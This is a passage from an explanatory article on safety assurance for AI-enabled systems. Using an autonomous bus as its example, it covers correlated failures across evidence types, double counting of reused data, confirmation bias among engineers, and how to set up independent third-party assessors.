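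A single ranking for all questions would be misleading, however. Ten years of monitoring might include no child running out from behind a van at night, so a simulator that engineers have checked against track runs would be better evidence for that situation. Maghool and Ceravolo call their hierarchy a first attempt and designed it to find bias in AI systems, not to assess physical safety. A reviewer can use it to look for what is missing from a case, but shouldn't add up the levels to get a score.

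### When the evidence agrees for the wrong reason

A proof, a simulation and a set of measurements can all support the same wrong conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. If the engineers assumed that every obstacle stands on the road, for example, their proof, simulator and list of encounters would all leave out a steel beam sticking out from the back of a lorry at windscreen height. If each method misses a given fault one time in ten, all three miss it only one time in 1,000 when the misses are independent, but one time in ten when they miss it for the same reason.

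The best reply is to make the methods substantially different. A separate team can choose the test situations, and the evaluators can measure distances with a different type of sensor from the one on the bus. Monitoring can reveal faults that no team thought of, although sometimes only after an accident. None of this guarantees independence, so reviewers should be wary of any case that multiplies small probabilities without explaining why the misses are unrelated.

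Double counting is harder to notice, because it can result from the same exchange of information that makes the methods useful together. Suppose engineers tune the simulator on the 3,000 encounters, find that it also shows no breach, and present this as a second confirmation. If a reviewer starts with even odds that the sensors are good enough, and one piece of evidence multiplies those odds by ten, the probability rises to 91%. A second, independent piece of the same strength would raise it to 99%, but a simulation that only reproduces the first piece should leave it at 91%.

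Engineers can prevent this by recording which data went into each piece of evidence. The 3,000 encounters can support the claim about distance errors and also help build the simulator, but evaluators then need other encounters to check the simulator. Reusing data is fine as long as nobody treats the result as new support for the same claim.

Confirmation bias is a particular problem for assurance cases because the people who write them set out to show that a system is acceptable. Maghool and Ceravolo describe a data scientist who believes that large payments are the best sign of fraud and builds a fraud detector around payment size. The scientist then evaluates the detector on examples of large frauds that it catches, and leaves out the small, sophisticated ones that it misses. An engineer who is sure that the bus brakes well could treat each bad run as a faulty recording.

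Deciding in advance on the acceptance criterion and the rules for excluding runs removes some of this freedom, and outside assessors can remove more. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a process in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected members of the public and examine the system's data, results and development. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. The process uncovered specific problems in both systems, but the researchers regard this as early evidence and call for larger and longer studies.

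Outsiders may also lack access to important data, and an assessor who hopes for more work from the manufacturer has a reason to be lenient. The bus company could reduce that incentive by letting a regulator choose the assessor and paying the same fee whatever the verdict. It could also ask the assessor to write the strongest case against putting the bus into service, and require its own engineers to answer each point with evidence.
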